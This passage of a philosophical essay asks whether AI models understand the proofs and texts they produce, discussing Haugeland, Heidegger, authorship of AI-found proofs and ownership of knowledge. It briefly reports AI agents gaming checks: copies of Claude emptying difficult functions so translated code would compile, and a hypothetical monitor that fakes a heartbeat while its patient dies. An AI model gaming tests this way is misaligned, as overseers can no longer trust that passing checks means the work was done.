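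The argument goes back to William Thurston's essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston, who also won the Fields Medal, asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and answered that proving theorems is only part of it. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a long computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to understand why it was true. A commenter called nicf, in an online discussion of the passage, agrees with this account.

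Thurston also described his own effect on a subject. In the 1970s, he proved so many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the field and warn students away from it. He had given them answers when they wanted understanding. The medallists fear that AI will have the same effect, but Thurston had it without a machine, and nobody doubts that he understood foliations. A prover can understand a subject very well while everyone else learns little from the proofs.

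The medallists are therefore mainly concerned with what people understand. Their declaration could be entirely correct whether models understood their proofs perfectly or not at all. The medallists do refer to "AI-conceived ideas", but they say these would never be fully alive unless mathematicians took them up. That claim is about mathematics as a discipline, so it isn't evidence of what happened in the system that had the idea.

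Two mathematicians who disagree with the declaration also discuss human understanding. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups is thousands of pages long, more than any one person can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. He sees building on machines' proofs as no different. But each part of the classification was understood by at least one person, whereas there may have been large parts of the Riemann proof that no human had read in the first days after it appeared. Mathematicians may well come to understand those parts, since hundreds attended a lecture on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann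 hypothesis* reports.

Gowers, who holds a Fields Medal too, explains in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He doesn't want to call either temperament wrong. He recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11 by studying the differences between successive cubes. The differences between 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 are 1, 7, 19 and 37, and the differences between those are 6, 12 and 18, which increase by 6 each time. He found a similar pattern for higher powers. He proved nothing about Fermat's theorem, but the work later helped him understand polynomials much better.

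The story shows that solving a problem and understanding it are only loosely connected. Gowers gained understanding without solving the problem, and the medallists worry about solutions that bring people no understanding. But a proof is still some evidence that the prover understands the subject, because a long and original proof is hard to produce without some grasp of it, whether or not readers gain any.

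Gowers adds that his own research group had tried to make computers prove theorems by working out how people do it. Language models now prove theorems without those insights into human reasoning. So their developers didn't need a theory of mathematical understanding, just as evolution produced mathematicians without one.

### How a model could show that it understands its own proof

A model can produce a valid proof and still have a poor grasp of it. It might have reached each step by a local rule of thumb and let Lean reject the failures, without understanding why the whole proof works. The kind of ability that Hills and Woodward describe, such as being able to say what would happen if things were different, would be evidence of a better grasp.

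The Riemann hypothesis offers an unusually good test. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that resembles the zeta function and has the same kind of symmetry, but has zeros in places the hypothesis would rule out. Any correct proof of the hypothesis must therefore fail at some step when applied to their function. A tester could ask the model which step fails. The general explanation, that the function lacks the zeta function's connection with the primes, is in textbooks, so giving it would prove little. But no textbook identifies the step of this new proof that depends on that connection, and anyone could check the model's answer against the Lean files.

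Another test is whether the model can use the idea again. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a still more general form of the hypothesis. A model that understood the proof should be able to predict, before attempting the extension, which parts will carry over and which need replacing. It should also be able to recognise when the chain of lifts applies to an unrelated problem, as OpenAI's model did with Sauer's trick.

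A third approach is to judge how well the model can simplify. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), Letovsky suggests that a comprehensible proof is largely a short one, given a shared library of definitions. An AI may make a proof needlessly long by failing to define something it uses repeatedly. By this measure, the Riemann proof improved fast, since the version of 25 November was more than 200 times shorter than the original. Claude contributed to it, though how much is unclear. But the version the same group called the readable edition has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one, so length can't be all that matters. A good definition shortens a proof by capturing something important, which a clever abbreviation may not do.

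The most demanding test is to have the model explain the proof to someone else. Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that mathematicians should give academic credit for "motivated explanations", which are roughly those that make each idea seem like something the reader might have thought of. A tester could remove an important lemma, give a mathematician the model's explanation of the rest, and see whether it helps them reconstruct the lemma. Mayne and colleagues scored explanations in a similar way, by how much they helped an observer.

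The explanations available so far would probably not do well. Rubinstein has written a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, including Claude. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and works through the simplest case in full. But it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright, relying on the Lean version for the missing proofs. The draft took only two days, and a human expert could hardly have done more in that time. Still, it shows that Claude did not immediately have a complete account that people could follow, even though it had a complete proof and had helped to find it.

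Any of these tests would need a comparison with a model that had no part in the discovery, because a new copy of Claude has no memory of finding the proof and reads the files as any other model would. If the other model could locate the critical step and explain it equally well, passing the test would be evidence of understanding the proof, but not evidence that this understanding had produced it. To learn whether Claude understood the argument while inventing it, researchers would have to ask it the same questions before the proof was complete.

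## The argument that models have no stake in the work they produce

If Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it would have no career or reputation to lose by failing. Some philosophers think that a system with nothing to lose cannot understand what it is doing, however good its results are. The best-known form of this argument comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn."

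### Stories that seem to need a reader who cares

Haugeland proposed testing whether a program understands a text by seeing whether it can use the text to answer the questions that competent people could. He used very short stories, which Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* reproduces, to show how much the test requires.

Some of them require only common sense or a grasp of the situation. To understand "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", the reader has to know that people hang up wet raincoats. In another story, a man called Khoja sees the moon in a well and tries to pull it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock and then breaks loose, and Khoja falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. The reader has to infer Khoja's mistaken belief because it isn't stated in the story.

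Haugeland thought other stories required a reader with a sense of self. In one, a friend of his had a pet rat that followed her around the campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled out the rat, and passers-by applauded. German has different words for "sheepish" depending on whether it means simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating the woman's embarrassment. He also argued that only a being with a sense of itself, which can be "awkwardly compromised", can be embarrassed.

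In one of Aesop's fables, a farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake bites his animals. He then brings it sweets and suggests that they make friends, since they are even. The snake refuses, because the farmer can never forget his son, nor the snake its tail. A reader who only counted the injuries on each side might find the farmer's offer reasonable. To see why it can't work, the reader has to know that nothing can make up for the death of a child, and Haugeland thought that knowing this takes personal involvement.

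He concluded that a reader must care about who it is, as a being that lasts through time, and that "only such a being can read". He thought most everyday conversation also required this, and made exceptions only for narrow domains such as chess and airline reservations.

If Haugeland's conclusion is a prediction about what computers can do, it was wrong. By his own test, current models can read these stories. They translate "sheepishly" in the rat story with a German word for embarrassed, such as *verlegen*, and can explain why the snake refuses. The rat story contains the clue needed for the translation, since the woman undresses in front of strangers, and the models' training text describes many people in embarrassing situations.

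### Heidegger's notion of care

Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, accepts that models now meet most of Haugeland's challenges but defends Haugeland's conclusion. Lemelin interprets it through the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, whom Haugeland wrote about later in his career. For Heidegger, care is the basic structure of a human life rather than a feeling of affection. People find themselves in circumstances they didn't choose, are absorbed in what is in front of them, and act with a view to what they might become. These three aspects correspond to past, present and future, and none can exist without the others.

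Lemelin finds the same three aspects in the abilities that Haugeland's stories require. Following a system of rules, as in chess, concerns the present. Common sense is inherited from the past, and guessing how a mystery novel will end concerns the future. These may be separate skills in a model, but Lemelin argues that in a person they are inseparable parts of caring about one's own life.

Lemelin's example is a biologist who studies cell division. Her results affect her plans, her self-esteem and her relations with other people, and she cares about getting them right. She therefore corrects her ideas to fit the details she observes, instead of forcing those details into her own categories. He thinks cells are there for her to understand only because she cares in this way. A model has no such concern, so in his view it has no world for its words to be about.

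Lemelin rejects what he calls additive theories, which hold that people and machines share the same skills and people have something extra, such as a sense of self. He favours a transformative theory, which holds that caring changes the skills themselves. He adapts the distinction from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argued that reason makes human perception different in kind from animal perception. On Lemelin's view, a model's skill with text and a person's understanding are different capacities, even if they produce the same words. He therefore rejects the common argument that a model could understand in its own way, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

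However, two capacities *could* differ in kind, but that doesn't show that these two do. The one sign of a difference that Lemelin gives is that models are indifferent to the effects of what they write, sometimes with terrible consequences for users. This is a serious problem, but people who care about many things can also be careless with words, and developers can train a model to respond better to a user in distress. Without a more reliable sign, the claim that caring transforms a skill needs an argument.

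### The argument step by step

Haugeland's argument is easier to test as a list of premises:

1. Understanding a story, or most of what people say, requires grasping what matters in it.
2. Things matter only to a being that has something at stake.
3. A language model has nothing at stake.
4. Therefore, nothing matters to a language model.
5. Therefore, a language model cannot understand stories or most of what people say.

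Step 4 follows from the second and third premises, but step 5 doesn't follow from the rest. The first premise is about what matters to the farmer and the snake in the story, while step 4 is about what matters to the reader. Similarly, a dentist who has lost all her teeth can't have a toothache, but she can still tell that a patient has one.

To close the gap in the argument, Haugeland's defenders need another premise, that only a being to whom things matter can grasp what matters to others. The strong version of this premise requires the reader to care about the thing in question, such as a particular farmer's loss. The weak version requires only that the reader has cared about something at some time.

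### The indifferent expert

Suppose a pensions lawyer finds her work tedious and will retire tomorrow. She reads a divorce settlement and sees that one clause will leave the wife without an income at 70. She doesn't care about pensions or about this couple, and nobody would trace a mistake to her. She still understands the settlement, including what it would do to the wife, so the strong version of the argument, which says that understanding requires a stake in the work, is false.

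A con artist is an even clearer case of someone who understands what matters to another person without caring about it for their sake. He may understand exactly how afraid a widow is of losing her house, and use her fear to get her money.

A case from neurology also shows that someone can still know what matters to people after that knowledge has stopped guiding his own life. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio reported in 1991 on a man who made disastrous decisions about money and relationships after an operation for a brain tumour. He showed little emotional response to things that would upset most people. But on tests about imaginary social situations, he did as well as healthy people at suggesting what someone might do, foreseeing the consequences and reasoning about moral dilemmas.

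These cases don't refute the weak version, because all three people have cared about something, as every human being has. The lawyer may be bored by pensions, but she knows what it is like to worry about money, and her understanding of the settlement could depend on that. Examples of human experts therefore can't settle the question.

If the third premise is true and a language model has never cared about anything, it is a test case for the weak version. Suppose the model can explain why the snake refuses, predict how the farmer would react to a second gift, and identify what would have to change for the two to reconcile. On an ability-based account, the model then grasps what matters to them, and the weak version is false. Someone who replies that the model cannot really grasp this because it does not care is assuming what the argument was supposed to prove.

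The weak version is more convincing when applied to what it feels like to lose a child, since experience plausibly matters for understanding grief. But the argument was meant to cover nearly all conversation. It has even less force in mathematics, because a proof has more in common with chess, which Haugeland exempted, than with Aesop's fable. OpenAI's model solved hundreds of open problems, and as far as anyone knows, it didn't care about any of them.

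### Stakes that come from staying alive

Biological accounts say that stakes come from having to stay alive. A rock goes on existing if nothing disturbs it, but an animal has to keep finding food and avoiding danger. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that living things are concerned for their own existence because they have to keep renewing themselves. A language model is more like the rock, because its weights are stored in files that it doesn't have to maintain and a company pays for the electricity to run it.

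Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, suggests how evolution made such concerns so persistent. Hunger bothers an animal until it eats, and the animal can't easily turn it off. Animals whose signals were wrong or easy to ignore tended to die out. Spivak therefore describes bodies as a record of "who died and who thrived", much as the internet is a record of language. A language model has learned from the record of language, but no long history of survival has shaped it.

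Without Why's *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* reports a related question, raised in a public discussion in July 2026, of whether something without a vulnerable and finite body could care, or really understand beings that do. The essay calls current AI indifferent because it can work out how to reach a goal but not why the goal is worth reaching. It also points out that people usually find that they already care about something rather than deciding to.

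Staying alive is clearly not enough for understanding, since a bacterium swims towards sugar but doesn't understand stories. It is less clear whether staying alive is necessary. The woman with the rat was in no danger, and people care about things that will happen after their deaths. A defender can say that concern for one's dignity grew out of concern for survival. That may be how animals came to care about dignity, but it doesn't show that this is the only way to come to care about it.

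Haugeland's own view doesn't depend on biology either. Lemelin explains that by "death" Haugeland meant the collapse of a way of making sense of the world, not the end of an organism. A scientist faces this kind of death when her whole field turns out to rest on a mistake. It doesn't require a living body, so a machine could conceivably have a stake in this sense.

*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* also points out some irony in the biological argument. Philosophers once denied that animals had minds because animals couldn't calculate, and many now deny that machines have minds because machines lack the feelings that people share with animals. This doesn't refute either argument, since a mind might need both calculation and feeling, but it is a reason to ask why a mind would need each of them.

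Spivak thinks that people will eventually build machines that care, and imagines an AI that looks after the servers it runs on and will lose its weights forever if it fails. Suppose that engineers put a current model in this position without changing its weights. The model would then have something to lose, at least in the sense that its existence depended on its work. But it would process Aesop's fable exactly as before, and it is hard to see why it would understand the fable any better. Spivak agrees that this arrangement would not be enough. The decay of the servers would have to bother the AI, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop the bother. He says he doesn't know how to specify this.

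### Bearing the cost of being wrong

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgement into seven stages, from taking in information to reaching a verdict, and describe a "fault line" between people and models at each. Two of these fault lines concern stakes. The first is that emotions and goals guide people's thinking, whereas a model only calculates. The second is that people's mistakes can damage their relationships, livelihoods and sense of who they are, whereas a model's errors "carry no internal repercussions". They conclude that a model only predicts words, without the commitment that a person's judgement involves.

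Some of their other fault lines conflict with the evidence. For example, they say that models don't construct causal explanations, but the copy of Claude that found the memory fault in Bun's new code had to construct one. The argument about the consequences of error doesn't depend on these other fault lines and could still be right.

But courts often disqualify judges who have something to gain or lose from a case, because such a stake can distort their judgement. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that a judge should have no stake in who wins but should have one in being right, since she might be embarrassed if a higher court overturned her decision. That is a better version of the requirement, but the retiring lawyer still doesn't meet it, because she wouldn't have minded being wrong. She nevertheless judged correctly that the clause would ruin the wife.

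"Internal repercussions" could also mean correcting one's reasoning after an error, rather than suffering for it. When a historian discovers that a letter is a forgery, she should stop relying on it and reconsider whatever she concluded from it. If she goes on citing the letter, her judgement is poor no matter how bad she feels. Models can make this kind of correction during a task, as the copies of Claude did when they rewrote code that had failed its tests. However, the correction normally does not change the model's weights, so it can be lost when the task ends.

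People are careful partly because they fear the consequences of their mistakes. A surgeon who might kill a patient will usually check the notes twice. A model has no such fear, so developers have to make it careful through training or software that checks its work. If they don't, it may be careless even about things it understands. This is a good reason to supervise models, but it concerns their reliability more than their understanding.

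### Whether training or goals create a stake

Developers train models with losses and rewards, which are only numbers for adjusting the weights. The model doesn't normally receive them as input, though their names suggest something it could suffer or enjoy. A low reward leads to a slightly different model, and this change harms the old one only if it had some interest in staying as it was.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that training on human feedback teaches a model to behave as if it had preferences, without giving it any values. They cite a model that consistently answered that no one should harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but accepted torturing her for the same purpose. The model seems to have learned to reject harassment without learning how it compares with torture. This is good evidence that the model failed to grasp what matters. But the model is at least a year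 old, and the finding doesn't show that it failed because it had no stake in its answers.

Proponents' further claim that feedback training only adjusts statistical tendencies doesn't show that models have no stake in their work, because natural selection could be described in a similar way. It changed how often animals behaved in certain ways, and some of the resulting animals care about things. Their stake lies in the hunger, fear and attachment that selection produced, and training might conceivably produce something comparable in a network. Researchers would have to study the trained network to find out, because a description of its training can't settle the matter.

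A system can pursue a goal without having a stake in the outcome. A chess program pursues checkmate, but it is no worse off when it loses. Spivak distinguishes pursuing a goal from caring with the example of a computer that looks after a patient, where success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer could succeed by installing a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. Someone who cared about the patient would realise that the measurement had become meaningless and rush to check on them. In Spivak's terms, people who care are answerable to the thing itself, beyond any particular goal or measurement.

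The copies of Claude that translated Bun did something similar when they emptied difficult functions to make the code compile. But the copies that reviewed the translation considered the purpose of that test and rejected some code that compiled, although they had been instructed to look for mistakes. People vary in this too, and teachers who care about their pupils sometimes teach only what is in the exam.

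Researchers could test how often an agent abandons a measurement that is no longer useful. Spivak thinks a good score would not be enough, because the agent would also have to want the work to go well. He finds that current models still do poor work unless he keeps checking it, and never return to an unfinished project unless he asks them to.

The third premise is therefore plausible for a model that only answers questions. It is less certain for an agent with a long-term goal, a memory and a limited budget. Such an agent can lose things it needs, but nobody has shown that losing them would matter to it.

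### Who signs the paper

The argument about stakes has a practical counterpart in a dispute over who should be the author of mathematics that AI produces. In June 2026, a working group of 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). More than 2,600 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Under the declaration, human authors are solely responsible for the correctness of their results, whatever tools they used, and nobody should give credit or responsibility to an automated system.

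AI companies have adopted other practices. OpenAI's paper on a Paul Erdős problem about distances between points lists only "OpenAI" as its author. The blog Computational Complexity had earlier named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Its post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) recounts Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI's reply that the whole company had achieved the result. Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). In February 2026, four physicists tried a compromise by including Kevin Weil of OpenAI as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett's *What does generative AI mean for science?*

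Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which excludes AI tools from authorship on the grounds that they cannot take responsibility for the work. This reason concerns accountability, so even a model that understood a proof perfectly would be ineligible.

The rules also allow people to sign work that they don't fully understand. The Leiden Declaration would let Alpöge, but not Claude, sign the Riemann proof as its author, even if Claude understood it better. OpenAI's practice separates authorship from understanding even further, because a company can sign a paper that none of its employees fully understands. But a company can be accountable, and OpenAI withdrew or repaired its faulty October proofs.

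Publishers of memoirs have long separated authorship from writing. Price, in *assisted authorship*, gives the example of the tennis player Andre Agassi, who had the ghostwriter J. R. Moehringer write his memoir. Agassi offered Moehringer credit as a co-author, but Moehringer declined. Agassi's name is on the cover, and nobody calls him a fraud, because the book is about his life and readers will hold him to what it says.

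Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, similarly defines the author as the person who can answer for a text. This can mean answering questions about the text, which takes understanding, or being held responsible for its faults, which takes something to lose. Bjerre seems to want an author to do both, since he worries about AI eroding people's ability to understand and evaluate their work. A model can often answer questions about a proof, but it can't pay damages or lose its job. The premise that models have nothing at stake therefore helps much more in deciding who should be accountable than in deciding what understands.

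A column in Communications of the ACM argues that people already know that models can't make commitments, because they blame the designers when a model causes damage. But an employer often has to pay for an employee's mistakes, and nobody concludes from this that the employee doesn't understand the job. Epoché Magazine (2023) draws on Haugeland to warn against giving grave responsibilities, such as translating asylum petitions, to algorithms that can't be responsible. That warning would be reasonable even if the algorithms understood every petition, since an applicant harmed by a mistake needs someone to hold to account.

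Anthropic gives credit according to who did the work. The Leiden working group answers that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it. Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, argue that creative work has always depended on archives and other people's labour, and that the image of the solitary author hides this. Human mathematicians also depend on others' work, so that dependence can't be the whole reason for excluding models from credit. Excluding them also doesn't guarantee that people are credited. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, points out that mathematicians usually cite the proofs they rely on directly, but not the earlier work behind those proofs. As AI proofs build on one another, the human contributions will drop out of the citations.

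The value of a result is separate from the credit for it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász compares mathematics with medicine, where it would seem absurd to do without a cure for cancer so that researchers could keep the experience of looking for one. A cure matters to patients whether or not its discoverer cared about them, and a theorem can be useful in the same way.

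*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that universities stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations. These test how well a person understands a proof, no matter who or what produced it. An examiner could question a model about a proof in the same way, without first deciding whose name belongs on the paper or whether the model cares about the answer.

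## The argument that understanding means owning what one knows

Examiners hold oral examinations partly to find out whether candidates have made their knowledge their own or only memorised it. Some philosophers think that making knowledge one's own separates understanding from merely having information, and that a language model has only the information. The idea is old, and people who hold it mean several different things by "own".

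### Statues, birds and borrowed opinions

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that someone who has never been to Larissa, but has a true opinion about the road, can guide people there as well as someone who knows the way. He explains why people still value knowledge more by comparing true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless their owners tied them down. True opinions also escape from the mind until a person ties them down with "an account of the reason why", in the translation that Haslanger gives her students in *Text Analysis Presentation*. They then become knowledge and stay. Socrates thinks that successful politicians have true opinions but not knowledge, like soothsayers who say many true things without knowing what they are talking about. His evidence is that the politicians could never teach anyone else to be like them.

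Plato's *Theaetetus* distinguishes possessing knowledge from holding it. Someone who keeps birds in an aviary possesses them all, but holds only the one he has just caught. Socrates uses this to explain how a man who knows his numbers can still think that 7 and 5 make 11. The man reaches for the 12 in his memory and catches the 11, as he might catch a dove instead of a pigeon. GPT-4o did something similar when it explained a rhyme scheme and then broke it.

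The best-known version of the idea comes from John Locke's *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Locke wrote that other men's opinions, floating in our brains, make us no more knowing, even if they happen to be true. He compared borrowed wisdom to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves and dust when the borrower tries to use it.

This sounds like a description of a language model, which is trained on what other people have written. But most human knowledge also comes from other people. People know their dates of birth only because someone told them, and very few have checked that Antarctica exists. Plato's Socrates accepts that judges who are rightly persuaded by hearsay about a robbery reach a correct verdict without knowledge, because only an eyewitness could know what happened, but this standard also implies that historians know almost nothing about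 the past.

Locke's point is more convincing about understanding. The girl whose father told her about the faulty wiring could come to understand why the house burned down by working out how a bad connection heats up and ignites nearby material, even though the explanation was originally her father's. Locke's fairy money suggests a good test, which is whether the borrower can use what was borrowed. OpenAI's model passed this test when it used borrowed theorems to solve open problems.

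The girl would then own the explanation in the sense of *integration*, because it would connect with the rest of what she knows. Philosophers also use "ownership" to mean *commitment* (standing behind a claim), *responsibility* (deserving praise or blame for what one knows or says), or *first-person awareness* of a thought as one's own. A person can have any of these without some of the others.

### Integration with the rest of what one knows

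Knowledge that connects with nothing else can't amount to understanding why something is so. A schoolboy may learn that whales are mammals and that mammals breathe air, and still say that whales breathe water. He can recite both facts, but he doesn't understand what it means for a whale to be a mammal.

Nobody's knowledge is fully integrated, though. An accountant who uses compound interest all day may never think of it when she looks at her own credit-card debt, but she still understands compound interest. Understanding something therefore requires connecting it to the most directly relevant knowledge, but not to everything one knows.

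It is hard to tell from correct answers alone whether a system's knowledge is integrated. The philosopher Gareth Evans illustrated the problem with a tiny language of ten names and ten predicates, which together make 100 sentences, such as "Ann is tall". One person could learn the meanings of all 100 sentences separately. Another could learn the 20 words and one rule for combining them. Both would get the same marks in a test on the 100 sentences. But if a brain injury wiped out the second person's grasp of "Ann", he would lose exactly the ten sentences about her. If he learned an eleventh name, he would understand ten new sentences at once, while the first person would have to learn each of them.

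Martin Davies developed this idea into a definition of tacit knowledge, which guides what people do even if they can't state it. One of his conditions, causal systematicity, requires related performances to have a common cause inside the system, as the second person's ten sentences about Ann do. Davies thought neural networks couldn't have tacit knowledge, but Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can, because some features of their design let them meet his conditions. The 28 neurons that help one model add numbers, months, weekdays and hours look like such a common cause. Researchers could test this by removing them, much as the injury removed "Ann".

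The philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim distinguish two kinds of knowledge by how far each extends beyond a task. *Instrumental* knowledge is what a system gains by performing a task, which for a language model is predicting the next word. *Worldly* knowledge, the ordinary human kind, draws on a structured model of things in the world and how they affect one another. For example, a rat that has learned to turn left for food has something like instrumental knowledge, and if it takes a sensible new route when the passage is blocked, it also has some worldly knowledge. Yildirim and Paul accept that language models have instrumental knowledge, and think the models may recover worldly knowledge to some degree.

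Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply in *LLMs don't know anything* that this treats language models as agents when they are only models. A meteorologist's computer model of the atmosphere, for example, helps people know tomorrow's weather without knowing anything itself. The objection is reasonable for a program that only produces forecasts for people to read. It is less convincing for the copies of Claude that rewrote Bun, because they used what they had learned about the code to decide what to do next.

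Of the different senses of owning knowledge, integration is the one that understanding most clearly requires. Models can have it, to a degree that varies from subject to subject.

### Standing behind a claim

The modern source for ownership as commitment is the American philosopher Robert Brandom's article *Asserting* (Brandom, 2019), first published in 1983. In his view, people who assert something license others to rely on the claim and take on a responsibility to justify it if challenged. If a woman says that the bridge is closed, her neighbours may plan another route on her word, and they may ask how she knows. She can give her reasons or refer them to the police officer who told her. She is also committed to whatever follows from her claim, for instance that the bus can't cross the bridge, even if she hasn't thought of it.

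This suggests an argument that understanding a claim requires knowing what a speaker answers for in making it, namely what follows from it and what would count against it. Brandom's example of a creature without this knowledge is a parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is reliable, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured. People can be a little like the parrot. If a politician promises to abolish a tax and keep all the spending it pays for, but shrugs when asked where the money will come from, voters may well conclude that he doesn't understand his own budget.

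But a person may understand a view without holding it. A historian of astronomy can calculate the position of Mars in Ptolemy's system, in which the planets go round the Earth. She can say what the system implies and answer medieval objections to it without believing any of it. She probably understands it better than most of the people who did believe it. She needs to be able to tell what a follower of Ptolemy would be committed to, but she doesn't need to take on those commitments herself. Brandom's defenders could reply that she has plenty of other commitments, including some about what Ptolemy thought. That is true, but they would also have to explain what those commitments add to her grasp of the system.

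Unlike a parrot, a language model can usually say what follows from a claim and what would refute it. Researchers can separately measure whether it sticks to its claims.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models cannot have commitments. In Keshet's view, an agent has commitments only if its thoughts mean something to it and it can recognise its actions as its own. Keshet holds that language models meet neither condition, so their outputs are not "owned as commitments". For example, a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. Keshet also holds that moral responsibility requires commitments, and concludes that models aren't morally responsible for their outputs.

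Keshet also stresses, correctly, that a model's answers vary because a program picks each token partly at random, and that randomness is not choice. But this settles little, because developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and the model would be no more or less committed to its answers. Keshet's case therefore depends on the premise that a model's states mean nothing to it. Keshet supports this premise largely with Searle's and Harnad's arguments, and with the claim that models recognise patterns without any "grasp of meaning". The premise may be enough for Keshet's conclusion, which is about moral responsibility. But using the argument to show that models don't understand would be circular, because that is already one of its premises.

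In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton grants models much more. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower. When the user explains that they meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes the replica tower there. Leighton regards this as real participation in language, because the model adjusts to the norms of conversation and repairs a misunderstanding. But Leighton thinks the model still lacks the ability to recognise itself as bound by those norms, which is different in kind from following them well.

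### Whether a model can give its word

People often learn things by taking someone's word for them. Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that current models can't give their word, because that requires cooperation in a sense drawn from the philosopher Paul Grice. A cooperative speaker tries to be informative, relevant, clear and accurate for the sake of what the listener wants to find out. Almotahari calls the attitude behind this *discursive respect*, a disposition to give the other person's aim in the conversation its proper weight and to act accordingly.

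A model that developers have trained to be helpful might seem to have this disposition. Almotahari tests the idea indirectly, by asking what we would owe the model if it did:

1. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives respect of this kind owes it in return. Otherwise, they are taking advantage of the other person.
2. If models had discursive respect for us, or anything that played the same role, we would therefore owe it to them.
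3. We don't owe it to them. Someone who walks away from a person in mid-sentence should apologise or explain, but someone who closes a chat window while the model is answering has done nothing wrong.
4. So models don't have discursive respect, and can't speak cooperatively.
5. Giving one's word requires the ability to speak cooperatively, so models can't do it.

Almotahari makes an exception for very young children. Adults look after them in conversation and don't expect full cooperation, and Almotahari thinks children's speech passes on knowledge in a different way.

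The third step may show only that models can't be made to feel small. Almotahari suggests that we owe them no respect because nobody can harm them in this way. If that is the reason, our lack of obligation is little evidence of how well they serve a listener's aims. A guide at a railway station could be completely immune to rudeness and still care about getting her directions right. If travellers walked off while she was speaking, she wouldn't be bothered and would take the same care with the next person. Almotahari could answer that the guide is still owed respect as a person, and that an attitude which creates no such obligation isn't discursive respect. But then discursive respect includes a moral status as well as a way of speaking, and it is less obvious that a speaker needs that status to know what words mean.

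Almotahari needs that connection for the final part of the argument, about understanding, which relies on the philosopher Michael Dummett's comparison between truth and winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, wouldn't grasp what winning is. In the same way, Almotahari argues, nobody understands what it is for an English sentence to be true without knowing how to aim at truth when telling people things. Models can't aim at truth in the required way because they lack discursive respect. Almotahari concludes that they don't understand what it is for a sentence to be true, and asks how they could then know what sentences mean.

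One difficulty is that people can know how to do things they are unable to do, as a violinist with an injured hand knows how to play. Almotahari replies that the violinist only needs an obstacle removed, whereas a model would need something added, the kind of vulnerability that would make us owe it respect. But a violinist who has lost a hand would also need something added, and she still knows how to play. Almotahari also says that a head of department who has no respect for colleagues doesn't know how to achieve the department's aims. That seems wrong too, because a contemptuous head might know what a respectful one would do and not bother to do it. Almotahari offers the conclusion as a doubt for defenders of machine understanding to answer, not as a proof, and these cases largely answer it.

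### Responsibility for one's skills

Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* makes responsibility part of its definition of pragmatic understanding, the practical kind that a pianist has of the piano. On this account, people have pragmatic understanding of something if they have the skills to use it reliably for their own goals and are responsible for having gained those skills, in the sense that they deserve praise for it. Stuart thinks scientists often need such skills to grasp an explanation or a theory, so the condition would apply to much of science.

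Stuart supports the condition by comparing ordinary eyesight with a radiologist's ability to find a tumour in an X-ray. People with normal eyesight did nothing to earn it, and someone with slightly sharper eyes sees more detail but doesn't understand more. The radiologist understands something that other people with equally good eyes don't. She learned the skill through deliberate practice, and she can control how she uses it and teach it to others.

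The comparison is good, but the radiologist differs from other people in both what she can do and the praise she deserves. A different comparison separates ability from praise. A woman who grew up in Helsinki speaks perfect Finnish and can't remember making any effort to learn it. Her Scottish husband has studied the language for ten years and still gets the endings wrong. He deserves more praise, but she understands Finnish better.

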